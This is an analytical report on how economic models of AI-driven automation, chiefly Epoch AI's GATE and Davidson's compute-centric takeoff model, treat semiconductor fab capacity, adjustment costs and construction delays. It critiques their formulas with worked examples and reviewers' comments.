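# Chip factory capacity and its delays in economic models of AI automation

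## Why chip supply matters in models that work out their own automation date

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of an economy in which AI gradually takes over paid tasks. A modeller can assume how fast AI will improve and then calculate the effect on growth or wages. But in some models the pace of AI progress is endogenous, meaning that the model calculates it from how much the economy invests in AI and what that investment achieves. These models therefore also calculate the date of full automation, when AI can do every paid task. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes one such model, and *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, describes another, published by the research institute Epoch AI.

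Both models rest on a feedback loop. The economy invests part of its output in AI. Some of that money buys accelerators, the chips built to train and run AI models, and some pays for research into better chips and algorithms. This investment raises effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Developers use effective compute to train bigger models, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and to run more copies of trained models, which gets more of that work done. Output rises as a result, leaving more to invest in AI.

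The feedback is strong in these models. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, going from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them takes about 12 years if human investment alone drives progress. It takes about 5 years when partial automation also feeds back into research and spending. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, uses round, illustrative figures to explain the commercial incentive: a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does a knowledge worker's job might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and at such margins investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips.

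More spending on AI may not produce more chips quickly, because fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, take years to build. With its default settings, Epoch AI's model puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development from the start of the simulation, a result that Epoch AI (2025) called unrealistic when it announced the model. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gives the 2026 capital budget of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, as $60 billion to $64 billion. A model that works out its own automation date therefore needs a rule for how quickly the industry could turn a very large increase in spending into working chips, and nobody has observed an increase of that size.

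### How an accelerator gets made

A modern fab takes a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across, through hundreds of steps. In McKinsey Global Institute's list of the main ones, lithography machines print the circuit pattern, and other tools lay down thin films, implant ions, heat the wafer, etch material away, clean the surface and polish it flat. The wafer goes through this cycle many times. Each step needs its own kind of machine, plus metrology tools to check the work, and a fairly small set of vendors supplies them all. A fab at the leading edge, the most advanced generation in volume production, also needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies can manufacture chips at that level.

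The finished wafer holds processor dies, which are bare chips. A processor is of little use for AI on its own because it has to fetch enormous amounts of data, so accelerators also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

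Advanced packaging then joins the pieces. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), processor and memory sit on an interposer, a layer with vertical connections that carries data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two large processor dies with eight memory stacks this way, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* explains. It reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor. TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona but, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reported, flies them to Taiwan because all its packaging lines are there.

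An accelerator needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits how many accelerators manufacturers can ship. A new processor fab doesn't increase shipments in a year when memory or packaging is in short supply. Epoch AI represents the whole supply chain as a single cost of expanding compute, which keeps the model tractable but hides which part is limiting supply.

### More wafers, more fabs, better chips

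The quickest way to get more compute is to buy more of what existing fabs can make, but little is left to buy. TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6 percent of capacity in the results that S&P Global (2026) reviewed in July. Most of the remaining options reallocate existing capacity. TSMC is converting tools from its 5-nanometer generation to make 3-nanometer chips, its chief executive C.C. Wei said in remarks that appear in Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. AI firms can also take wafers from phones. SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Decoder, calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometer smartphone wafers would yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. But AI already takes just under 60 percent of that generation's output in 2026, and SemiAnalysis projects 86 percent for 2027, which would leave few phone wafers to take.

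Building fabs raises the limit on chip supply, but only after a delay. TSMC has nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants under way, Observer reported in October 2026. Construction of its second Arizona fab is complete, but high-volume production is not due until the third quarter of 2027. Of two further 3-nanometer fabs in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, one should start mass production in the first half of 2027 and the other a year later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

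The remaining route is to improve the chips, so that each dollar of hardware performs more operations. This ratio is called price-performance, and in the models its growth depends on research spending. A better design can raise it without a new factory, but a better manufacturing process usually requires one, because a chipmaker has to install the process in a fab. Each new process generation may also bring only a modest gain. TSMC expects its A14 process, due in mass production in 2028, to run 10 to 15 percent faster than its 2-nanometer process at the same power.

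### What is installed and what arrives each year

Fabs produce a flow of chips. The industry measures their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that can enter production. AI developers train and run their models on the stock of accelerators already installed. This stock changes slowly when the flow changes.

Suppose data centres hold 300 accelerators, fabs deliver 100 a year, and 30 percent of the installed chips drop out of the stock each year, the rate Epoch AI assumes. After one year the data centres hold 310. If the fabs instead deliver 200 a year, the stock is 410 after one year and about 540 after three. With deliveries of 100 a year, it would be about 320 after three years, so doubling output raises the stock by about two thirds over that period.

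A chip that is twice as good has the same effect on the total. After one year, 210 old accelerators survive and 100 new ones each do the work of two, which again makes the equivalent of 410 old chips. The better design does not speed up the chips already installed, whereas a better algorithm can run on them as soon as somebody loads it. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the 310 accelerators do the work of 620 at once, without any new chips. *GATE* accounts for this difference, which matters because algorithms have been improving fast. The studies it cites find that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months.

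In these models, the loop continues when chip supply is slow, but more of the progress comes from software. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out an objection to relying heavily on this result. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, so past some point a chip shortage may stall software progress too. If so, a model in which algorithmic research depends only on money will understate how much the shortage slows progress.

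### Delay, rising cost and ceiling

People use the word "lag" for three different obstacles. The first is a construction delay, a fixed time between the decision to invest in a fab and its first production. The second is an adjustment cost, an extra cost per unit that rises with the speed of expansion. The third is a ceiling, a limit on output that the industry cannot exceed at any price.

A simple example shows how a construction delay, a rising cost and a ceiling differ. An industry makes 100 accelerators a year, and $10 billion buys the capacity for another 100 a year if the expansion isn't rushed. A buyer spends either $10 billion or $40 billion at the start of year 1. With a construction delay of three years, new capacity starts producing in year 4, in proportion to the money spent. With a rising cost, it starts producing in year 2, but adding twice as much capacity within a year costs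 four times as much. With a ceiling, capacity is also quick and cheap to add, but output cannot exceed 150 a year.

| Obstacle | $10 billion: output in year 2 | $10 billion: output in year 4 | $40 billion: output in year 2 | $40 billion: output in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year construction delay | 100 | 200 | 100 | 500 |
| Cost that rises with speed | 200 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Ceiling of 150 a year | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

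In year 2, the extra $30 billion buys no additional accelerators if there is a delay, but it buys 100 more if the constraint is the rising cost. Spreading the same expansion over two years reduces the total from $40 billion to $20 billion under the rising cost, but saves nothing under the delay.

This difference compounds in a feedback loop. As AI makes the economy richer, a rising cost gets easier to pay, so each round of the loop can be shorter than the last. A three-year construction delay stays three years however rich the economy becomes, so income from this year's accelerators cannot bring chips from a new fab in less than three years. GATE includes the rising cost but no construction delay, which simplifies the math but is also a substantive assumption about how chip supply works.

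A delay in chip supply matters less when buyers can foresee their needs. A buyer who knows in year 1 what she will want in year 4 can order in year 1 and avoid the wait. This makes the automation date from GATE's baseline version harder to rely on, because its planner foresees the future perfectly and real chipmakers can't. The Decoder notes that the present AI build-out began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

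Real supply mixes the three. Wei's account of a fab is close to a pure delay, with two to three years to build it and one to two more for the ramp (the period in which a new fab works up to full output). SemiWiki quotes him as saying there are "No shortcuts." Elsewhere, paying more does seem to save a little time. Tom's Hardware reported that delivery times for chipmaking tools have risen from three to six months to as long as eight, and TSMC has reportedly placed orders at existing prices instead of haggling as usual. The same article mentions premiums that could raise some costs by up to 25 percent for customers who want more wafers than their allocation. These premiums look like an adjustment cost, but when the fabs are full they mostly move wafers from one customer to another and hardly change the world's supply of chips. A modeller who used them to estimate the slope of the cost curve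 would therefore be misled.

Some ceilings are temporary. When existing fabs are full, they limit output only until new ones open, so this ceiling is the construction delay seen over a shorter period. A limit on how many EUV machines ASML can build would last longer. Epoch AI also includes a permanent ceiling, based on how much heat computers could give off without severe environmental harm. It has no bearing on the next decade, because it is hundreds of millions of times the total capacity of the AI hardware counted in a 2023 estimate that Epoch cites.

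### What evidence there is

Construction records are the most direct source on delays. They show how long firms took to build fabs for ordinary profit, but not how fast a government or a very rich AI company could build them if it hurried. Data on capital costs show what a unit of capacity costs at the usual pace. The extra cost of building faster is harder to observe. Past shortages are the obvious place to look for it, provided one can tell new output from existing wafers that went to different buyers.

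Statisticians estimate the effect of research by comparing past spending with past gains in price-performance. Epoch AI's hardware figure comes from data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Such an estimate summarises what research achieved over those years, and extending it by several orders of magnitude is a guess about physics and engineering. Some inputs are based on even less evidence. Epoch AI, for example, bases its 30 percent depreciation rate on failures among the 18,688 graphics chips in Titan, a single American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019.

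Forecasts that count fabs, tools and packaging lines are most reliable a few years ahead, because most of the fabs that will matter in 2028 are already under construction. Even so, Tom's Hardware reported that, according to a deputy co-chief operating officer of TSMC, the company's expected equipment needs had grown to 1.9 times its original estimate by July 2026. Past industrial booms offer a rougher check by showing how fast manufacturers have grown under pressure, though usually with products much simpler than an accelerator.

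A modeller can isolate the effect of a delay by simulating the same economy with and without it and comparing the automation dates. The difference also depends on the model's other assumptions, including how well investors foresee the future and how easily software makes up for missing chips. Epoch AI recommends reading GATE's results as a qualitative description of how the loop behaves, not as precise quantitative predictions.

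## The GATE model: rising costs in place of construction delays

GATE does not include fabs. Investment becomes computing power within a year, and the only constraint on buyers is that the price rises more when they buy faster. Epoch AI knew that fabs take years to build, but the model uses build time only to help set how steeply the price rises.

*GATE* starts its calculation with the price of Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator for training when Epoch AI wrote the paper. An H100 cost about $30,000 and could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² over a year, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁸ operations a year. This ratio is the model's price-performance, H, which improves as the economy spends on chip research. In this report, the list price of compute is its cost at this rate.

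The compute stock, Q, then changes each year as follows:

change in Q = new compute − 0.3 × Q

The 0.3 is the depreciation rate. Chips in the Titan supercomputer lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, which implies a rate nearer 0.36, but replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. Epoch AI also gives obsolescence as a reason for a high rate. But Q measures operations, and an outdated chip performs as many as it did when new. Obsolescence therefore lowers Q only if owners switch old chips off, and the Titan failure data don't show how often they would do so.

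Another equation caps how much of the stock anyone can use:

usable compute = Q / (1 + Q/C)

C is the heat limit, 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying the best efficiency it expects from the current type of chip, about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, by 1 percent of the energy the Earth gives off in a year. If Q reached C, half of Q would be usable. Even the lowest setting for C is more than eight million times the starting stock of about 10²⁸, so in practice only the adjustment cost limits chip supply.

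### What a fast expansion costs

Equation 7 in *GATE* gives the total bill for a year's new compute. With the terms slightly rearranged, it is:

spending = V × [(a·x + 1)^χ − 1] / (a·χ)

V is Q divided by H, the list price of the whole existing stock. x is the year's new compute as a share of the stock, so x = 0.5 means buyers add half as much compute as the world already has. The timescale a, 2 years by default, and the exponent χ, 4 by default, set the steepness.

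With those defaults, the total cost is V × [(2x + 1)⁴ − 1] / 8. The same compute would cost x × V at list price, so buyers pay on average [(2x + 1)⁴ − 1] / (8x) times the list price. The last chip costs more than the average chip because each addition makes the whole expansion faster. It costs (2x + 1)³ times the list price, which comes from the slope of the cost curve.

| New compute as a share of the stock (x) | Yearly growth of the stock after depreciation | Average cost, as a multiple of list price | Cost of the last unit, as a multiple of list price | Total bill, as a multiple of V |
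|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.75 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 70% | 10 | 27 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 120% | 21 | 64 | 32 |

In a world whose installed chips would cost $100 billion at list price, adding $50 billion worth of compute in a year costs about $190 billion. Adding $100 billion worth costs $1 trillion, with the average H100 costing $300,000 and the last one $810,000. Doubling the stock within a year requires x = 1.3, because 0.3 only replaces failed chips, and costs 16 times the list price.

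Extra spending always buys more compute, however large the budget, but with diminishing returns. A budget of ten times V adds as much compute as the world already has, and a hundred times V adds a little over twice that amount.

Oddly, in the top row of the table, chips cost 2.3 times the list price even when the world only replaces those that fail, because the formula applies to every chip and not just to those that enlarge the stock. It's also unclear what the list price refers to. The $30,000 for an H100 was a market price that buyers paid while the AI industry was expanding quickly, so it already included some of the cost of expanding at that speed before GATE multiplied it.

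The mismatch appears in the model's own starting values. At list price, a stock of 10²⁸ operations a year is worth $10 billion, and Epoch AI sets initial spending on compute at $200 billion a year. In the formula, $200 billion buys 1.28 times the stock, at about $470,000 per H100. Some of the real $200 billion went on buildings and power, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The gap is partly due to the starting stock, which Epoch AI deliberately set at a tenth or less of the estimates it cites for the world's total, on the grounds that much of that hardware isn't available for AI training. With the largest of those estimates, 3 × 10²⁹, the stock's list-price value, V, becomes $300 billion, and the same $200 billion doesn't quite cover depreciation. That can't be right either, because AI firms were adding chips that year.

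Epoch AI's explanation of the formula also contains an error. In an example with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, it says that investing 100 percent of the current stock in a year means losing "around 70%" of the money to adjustment costs. With those values, the total cost is V × (x + x²/2). Setting this equal to V gives x = √3 − 1, or 0.73, so 73 percent of the money becomes compute and 27 percent goes to adjustment costs. If "100 percent" instead refers to the compute added, the loss is a third. Someone probably swapped the share that becomes compute with the share that is lost. The error doesn't affect the simulations, but it could mislead anyone who chooses settings based on the description. With the actual defaults, a budget of V loses 63 percent, which happens to be fairly close to the stated figure.

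### Where the defaults come from

Epoch AI chose the exponent by judgement rather than estimating it from data. Ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, has an exponent of 2 in GATE. Epoch AI assumed "substantially steeper costs" for chips because their supply chain is much harder to expand, and it chose 4, with a range of 3 to 5. This reasoning supports an exponent above 2 but gives no grounds for preferring 4 to 3 or 6. The settings for ordinary capital are also uncertain, since the published estimates of its timescale that Epoch AI cites range from roughly 0.1 to 10.

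Epoch AI based the timescale of 2 years, with a range of 1 to 4, on a study of past fab projects, in which building a fab and starting production took 1.6 to 2.2 years depending on the region. Epoch AI describes the reciprocal, one half, as the yearly rate at which the compute stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant.

Under the formula, buyers at x = 0.5 already pay 3.75 times the list price on average and 8 times for the last chip. The last chip stays within 10 percent of the list price only if the world adds less than 2 percent to its stock each year, a small fraction of what depreciation removes.

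A bigger problem is that the build time is how long one fab takes, whereas the cost scale concerns how much more each fab costs when many are built at once. If a hundred firms start building on the same day and there are enough crews and tools for all of them, all hundred fabs open two years later. The cost scale can't be inferred from the build time, because two industries could have identical build times and quite different costs of building many plants together. Inferring one from the other also skips a step, since fabs determine how many chips are produced each year, whereas the formula limits growth in the total number installed.

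The permitted ranges matter a great deal. This is the average cost multiple when the year's new compute equals the existing stock (x = 1):

| Timescale | Exponent 3 | Exponent 4 | Exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 3.75 | 6.2 |
| 2 years | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 4 years | 10 | 39 | 156 |

The highest multiple is nearly 70 times the lowest. The effect on compute is much smaller, because a planner facing steeper costs buys less. A budget of ten times V adds 214 percent to the stock with the settings that raise costs least and 47 percent with those that raise them most. Anyone can try these combinations in the online version of GATE. Epoch AI warns in its user guide that the solver can return wrong answers for some settings, and suggests changing the parameters slightly to see whether the results jump.

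### What the formula leaves out

GATE's most obvious omission is waiting time. The model moves in one-year steps, and money spent in one step adds to the stock by the next. A buyer willing to pay 64 times the list price for the last chip therefore waits no longer than a more patient buyer.

GATE also doesn't track fabs, so it has no measure of how much the industry can produce. Suppose the stock is 100 and chipmakers deliver 50 in a year, at an average of 3.75 times the list price. If they deliver another 50 the following year, when the stock has grown to 120, x falls to 0.42 and the average multiple drops to 3.1. The price should fall because the fabs already exist, but in the model it falls because more chips are installed.

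The difference shows up in a slump. If buyers order nothing for a year, depreciation cuts the stock to 70. When orders of 50 resume, x is 0.71 and the average multiple rises to 5.9. Real chipmakers would have idle fabs and would probably cut prices to fill them. GATE therefore gets the direction of the price change wrong after any interruption, although its planner has perfect foresight and would have little reason to interrupt its purchases.

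The formula also mishandles better chips, in this case by making chip supply grow too slowly. If a new design performed twice as many operations but used the same production lines and cost the same to make, the industry would deliver twice the compute for the same money. In GATE, x measures compute, not wafers, so a better chip counts as a faster expansion and incurs a higher adjustment cost. Starting from x = 0.5, doubling price-performance at constant spending raises new compute by only 36 percent.

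The formula treats the extra cost of expanding quickly as resources used up. At x = 1, this cost accounts for nine of every ten dollars spent. In reality, much of the extra spending in a boom would build fabs that keep producing for years, and some would go to chipmakers as profit, which their owners could spend or invest again.

These errors bias the results in different directions. GATE probably makes chips too easy to get for the first two or three years of a boom, because no amount of money can speed up fab construction that much. Later it may make them too expensive, because the new fabs would be running by then and the model doesn't account for the capacity they add.

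A smooth cost curve has practical advantages, but it seems unlikely that computational limits ruled out modeling a stock of fabs with construction delays. GATE's solver starts with a guess at every decision over 160 years, five numbers a year, and repeatedly adjusts all of them in whatever direction improves the outcome. That method works best when small changes in spending have small, immediate effects. But a stock of fabs would add only one number a year, and a two-year delay would span only two of the model's yearly steps.

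### Why the planner spends so much so early

In GATE, a single planner runs the world economy, and there are no companies, investors or market prices for chips. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. It chooses these divisions for all years in advance to maximize the value of consumption over time, discounting future consumption at 5 percent a year. In the baseline version, the planner knows exactly how much training it will take to automate each task.

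Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, estimate that such a planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. This is somewhat more than the nearly $20 trillion in the launch announcement, and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI after full automation. If spending $25 trillion now brings full automation forward by even a year or two, it may pay for itself.

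A cost that rises with speed gives the planner another reason to start early. Suppose the planner wants nine times as much compute, with no depreciation or improvement in chips. At list price, the extra compute costs 8 times V. Under the default formula, it costs about 10,400 times V if added in one year, 312 times V if the stock triples in each of two years, and 49 times V if the expansion is spread evenly over four years. A planner that foresees the need will therefore start years ahead, as it would with a construction delay.

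The formula limits compute much more than spending. If all $25 trillion went to hardware, it would buy 2,500 times the starting stock at list price. With the adjustment cost, it buys about 5.4 times the starting stock, at an average of nearly $14 million per H100. Using the larger estimate of the world's hardware, the average would still be about $1.2 million. The true figures in the simulation must be lower, since some of the $25 trillion pays for research, but it is hard to see what prices that high could correspond to. No chipmaker could use that much money, as TSMC's entire capital budget for 2026 is about a four-hundredth of $25 trillion.

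Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's AI investment figure with two optional features. The first is an "R&D wedge", which makes the planner underrate the returns to research, as a company would if rivals could copy its discoveries. Setting it to 10 barely changes investment in 2025. The second makes the planner unsure whether automation can go beyond 30 percent of tasks, with even odds that it stops there. Together, they lower AI investment from 24 to around 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending.

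They admit that they don't fully understand the remaining gap. Their possible explanations include fear of future regulation or heavy taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and human conformism, and they allow that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They don't list slow chip supply, which would explain part of the gap without appealing to psychology. An investor who can't get more chips until new fabs open couldn't usefully spend trillions of dollars today, however sure she is about AI. She would pay for fabs and equipment first, and even that spending would be limited by how many tools the suppliers can make.

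### Epoch AI's caveats and its critics

Epoch AI concedes much of this in *GATE*. It lists the adjustment cost for compute among the inputs that "remain highly uncertain", and says there is little evidence on how industries of this kind scale up. In the closing remarks, it says that advanced chip manufacturing capacity could constrain compute in ways the rising cost doesn't fully capture, and that modelling such bottlenecks explicitly could substantially change both the timing and the extent of AI deployment. This is probably the paper's most important caveat for anyone using GATE to estimate when full automation will happen.

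The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI. He called it an impressive achievement, recommended publication, and particularly praised the way it separates hardware improvements from software improvements. He also described its assumptions about adjustment costs as controversial and asked for the reasons behind its formulas, above all the one for the cost of adjusting capital. His request also applies to the chip formula, equation 7, which is a steeper version of the formula for ordinary capital and becomes the same formula when its exponent is 2.

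He was also concerned about the model's use of a planner. He noted that, leaving aside research spillovers, a planner makes the same choices as a sufficiently complete market. But real markets have taxes, subsidies and firms racing for a monopoly, and he expected that these distortions could have large effects on timelines. Still, he thought modellers have to start somewhere, and that a written formula at least gives people something definite to argue about.

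In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) began with GATE's default forecast of 23 percent world growth in 2027, to which each gave odds of about one in a thousand. Potlogea and Ho also call that figure extremely unlikely. Fradkin couldn't imagine the economy overcoming all its adjustment frictions within two years, and Benzell thought 2027 was too soon for the feedback from reinvestment to start. Neither mentioned fabs, but Benzell's objection about delay applies to fabs at least as well as to the rest of the economy.

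Full automation includes manual work, which requires building robots, and Benzell suggested that the world might need to replace most of its existing capital with a different kind. Fradkin compared this with electric cars, which are still far from replacing the existing fleet. GATE does not distinguish robots from other machinery, and its default timescale for all such capital is one year, compared with two years for chips. If Benzell and Fradkin are right, chip supply may not be the slowest part of the loop.

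Benzell wanted to drop the planner's optimising and let users set the saving rate themselves, which he says he told one of GATE's developers a year earlier. In his view, the planner's preferences do little except determine how much the world saves, and the saving rates they produce are unrealistic. His change would remove the $25 trillion result. It would also stop the planner from buying early, so the difference between a rising cost and a fixed delay should matter more. Benzell also pointed out that rival labs duplicate one another's training runs, so a given stock of chips achieves less than GATE assumes. With five leading labs, he would divide the training figures by five, though he guessed that this might add only a year's delay.

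But Fradkin also thought the module that turns money into effective compute contained too many assumed formulas, and he would have preferred a single elasticity linking spending to compute. A simpler rule would better reflect how little anyone knows, but it would represent fabs even less explicitly.

Potlogea and Ho reply to sceptics in general terms. They note that some AI researchers have the opposite complaint, that GATE is far too conservative, and that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until the growth rates look sensible may only be forcing the model to give the answer she wanted. This is a fair worry about a bottleneck whose strength nobody has measured, such as the one set by the exponent of 4. It applies less to a construction delay, because a modeller can calculate the delay from the dates when fabs broke ground and began production, without first looking at how it affects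 growth.

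## Other ways to model chip supply: spending limits, feedback loops and fixed delays

In GATE, a buyer can get any quantity of chips within a year, at a steeply rising price. The older model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead holds the price of a chip constant and limits how fast chip production can grow. Epoch AI wrote the code for this model too, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs.

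### A limit that rises every year

In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the largest training run determines which cognitive tasks AI can do, and the world's total compute determines how many copies of the AI can work on them. The framework assumes that developers will reach full automation by improving and scaling up current techniques, without a new paradigm, according to the summary from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). This assumption is part of the reason chips matter so much in the framework.

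New chips add to a stock:

stock next year = stock this year + world output × share spent on chips × price-performance

This equation has no depreciation, whereas GATE removes 30 percent of the stock each year.

Spending growth changes at a moment Davidson calls "wake up", when governments, investors and large companies notice how much AI could earn. In the simulation, this happens once AI can automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. From then on, chip production grows about as fast as chipmakers can expand, since buyers would pay for even more chips. Davidson points out that nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $10 billion.

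| Quantity | Earlier pace (per year) | Pace after wake-up | Range he considers possible | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced each year | 6% to 18% (industry revenue) | 22% | 10% to 40% | Spending reaches 10% of world output |
| Spending on chip research | 4% to 5% | 17% | 8% to 35% | 3% of world output |
| Share of world compute in the largest training run | 150% (2012 to 2018) | 75% | 55% to 450% | 10% of world compute |

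These are continuous growth rates, so at 22 percent, production multiplies by e^0.22, or about 1.25, in a year. Davidson calls his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The 22 percent is the average of the midpoints of three ranges. Davidson took 15 to 30 percent from TSMC's revenue growth, 20 to 30 percent from munitions production in the Second World War, and 10 to 25 percent from the time it takes to build a fab. For the last range, he assumed that the number of fabs could double in the two to five years it takes to build one, an assumption he thought aggressive. Build time therefore affects the number of chips only through this growth rate, and extra production doesn't have to wait for a fab to open.

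The ceiling therefore rises by a quarter each year. An industry that makes 100 accelerators a year at wake-up makes about 125 after one year and 241 after four, whether buyers offer $10 billion or $40 billion. At first, this allows more chips than a three-year construction delay would, because extra chips arrive within a year. Later, it can be too strict if buyers ordered many fabs at the start.

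The spending cap of 10 percent of world output hardly matters, because the simulation usually reaches AI that can do all cognitive work before spending gets that high. Davidson started from the roughly 60 percent of output that goes to wages and lowered that figure to 10 percent to allow for other costs of running AI and for the chance that AI labour earns less than human labour. His explanation also mentions a cap of 30 percent, apparently left over from an earlier draft.

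In the first years after wake-up, most of the extra training compute comes from chips that the world would have had anyway. Davidson estimated that the largest training run of 2022 could have grown 1,000 to 10,000 times before it used a tenth of the world's compute, and that room for growth of 10 to 100 times would remain by 2030. Spending on the largest run therefore grows at 97 percent a year at first (75 plus 22), and at 22 percent once developers have used up that room. The 75 percent figure is shaky, since Davidson arrives at 110 percent elsewhere. The model also doesn't separate AI chips from other chips, which he lists as a weakness. This matters more as AI uses up the wafers it can take from phones.

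AI speeds up chip production in this model only by speeding up the whole economy. If automation raises the growth of world output from 3 to 5 percent a year, chip production grows at 24 percent instead of 22. Davidson calls this conservative, since people would probably use AI to build fabs in particular if compute were scarce. But the model isn't conservative about how long fabs take to build. In his simplified equations, AI adds about 50 percentage points to growth once it does all cognitive work. Chip production would then grow at 72 percent a year and double at least twice in the time it takes to build one fab.

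In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, Greenblatt thought that GATE was better than Davidson's model at showing how AI earns money and how that money pays for more fabs. This seems right about the money, since GATE's planner can move any share of output into chips. Neither model has an advantage in how it handles fab construction.

### How long better chips take to matter

The number of operations a dollar buys depends on all the chip research ever done. When yearly research spending starts to grow faster, that total speeds up only gradually. Davidson calculates that if research spending doesn't speed up until AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, operations per dollar take more than ten years to reach their new growth rate. He worries that this is too slow, because investors might raise research spending in one jump, which the model doesn't allow. AI can shorten the delay by doing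 some of the research, although he assumes that 30 percent of chip research depends on physical equipment that AI can't replace.

The model also has an optional lag between designing a better chip and starting to manufacture it. The default is one year, an average over improvements that existing fabs can produce and ones that need a new fab. The lag would have to be longer if the toolmakers also needed new factories. Even after the lag, the better chips enter the stock only as fabs produce them.

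Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give rough figures for how these limits combine. Over the previous decade, higher spending multiplied the compute in the largest training runs by about 3 each year. He expects this factor to fall to about 2 while AI goes from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, as developers run into limits on budgets and on the number of AI chips in the world. He expects the yearly factor from cheaper compute to rise from about 1.3 to 1.6, and the factor from better algorithms to rise from 2.5 to 6.3. Effective compute in the largest runs would therefore grow about 20-fold a year instead of 10-fold, despite slower growth in chip spending. Nearly all of the acceleration comes from algorithms, so an error in the software assumptions could easily outweigh one in the chip assumptions.

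### A problem in the code

A critic who read the model's code found that making full automation harder can bring wake-up forward. The user sets the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and the gap, which is that requirement divided by the requirement for 20 percent of tasks. The code calculates the requirement for every other percentage from these two numbers. For 5 percent of tasks, it divides the requirement for all tasks by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7 (about 1.36).

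Davidson's best guesses are that AI needs 10³⁶ operations to do every task and that the gap between this and the requirement for 20 percent of tasks is a factor of 10⁴. AI then needs 10³² operations for 20 percent of tasks and about 10^30.6 for 5 percent. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute, while the requirement for 20 percent stays the same. The user changes the top number to 10³⁹ and the gap to 10⁷, which lowers the requirement for 5 percent to 10^29.5, about a twelfth of its earlier value. Wake-up, at 6 percent, and the faster growth of chip production both come about two and a half years sooner. It is hard to see why chipmakers should expand earlier when the last tasks are harder to automate.

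The critic rewrote the code so that requirements below 20 percent are fixed fractions of the requirement at 20 percent, and the shift in wake-up disappeared. Davidson answered that if tasks above 20 percent lie close together in difficulty, those below 20 percent probably do too. That is a reason to expect some connection, but the code makes it exact. In the report, Davidson also concedes that the code makes the distance from 1 to 20 percent half as large as the distance from 20 to 100 percent, though he thinks it is at least as large. He accepted this because in some scenarios a larger distance would have implied that 2022 AI could already do far more than 1 percent of tasks.

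The critic objects more broadly to changing one input at a time and treating the result as a fact about the world. Davidson's summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, offers lessons that he thinks hold even for people who reject his framework. One is that if the difficulty of full automation is fixed, a slower transition from 20 to 100 percent automation means that full automation arrives earlier. The model does produce this result when the user widens the gap and changes nothing else. But whatever slows the transition might also make AI a worse substitute for human researchers. When the critic also changed the inputs that reflect this, full automation came later.

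The same problem can occur with the chip inputs. Fab construction time affects both the one-year lag for better designs and the 22 percent growth in production, but these two inputs are independent in the model. If a user raises the lag to three years to represent slow construction, better chips arrive later, but the number of chips still grows at the same rate.

### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a later paper by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, improve chip technology and, with robots, produce more chips. The delay is shortest for software and longest for chip production.

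The reason, which Davidson had already given in 2023, is that better software needs no new chips, whereas a better chip design needs at least a production run and higher output needs new fabs. Software research is also almost entirely cognitive work, but building a fab includes physical work such as pouring concrete and installing tools, so AI can't run the production loop alone until robots can do those jobs.

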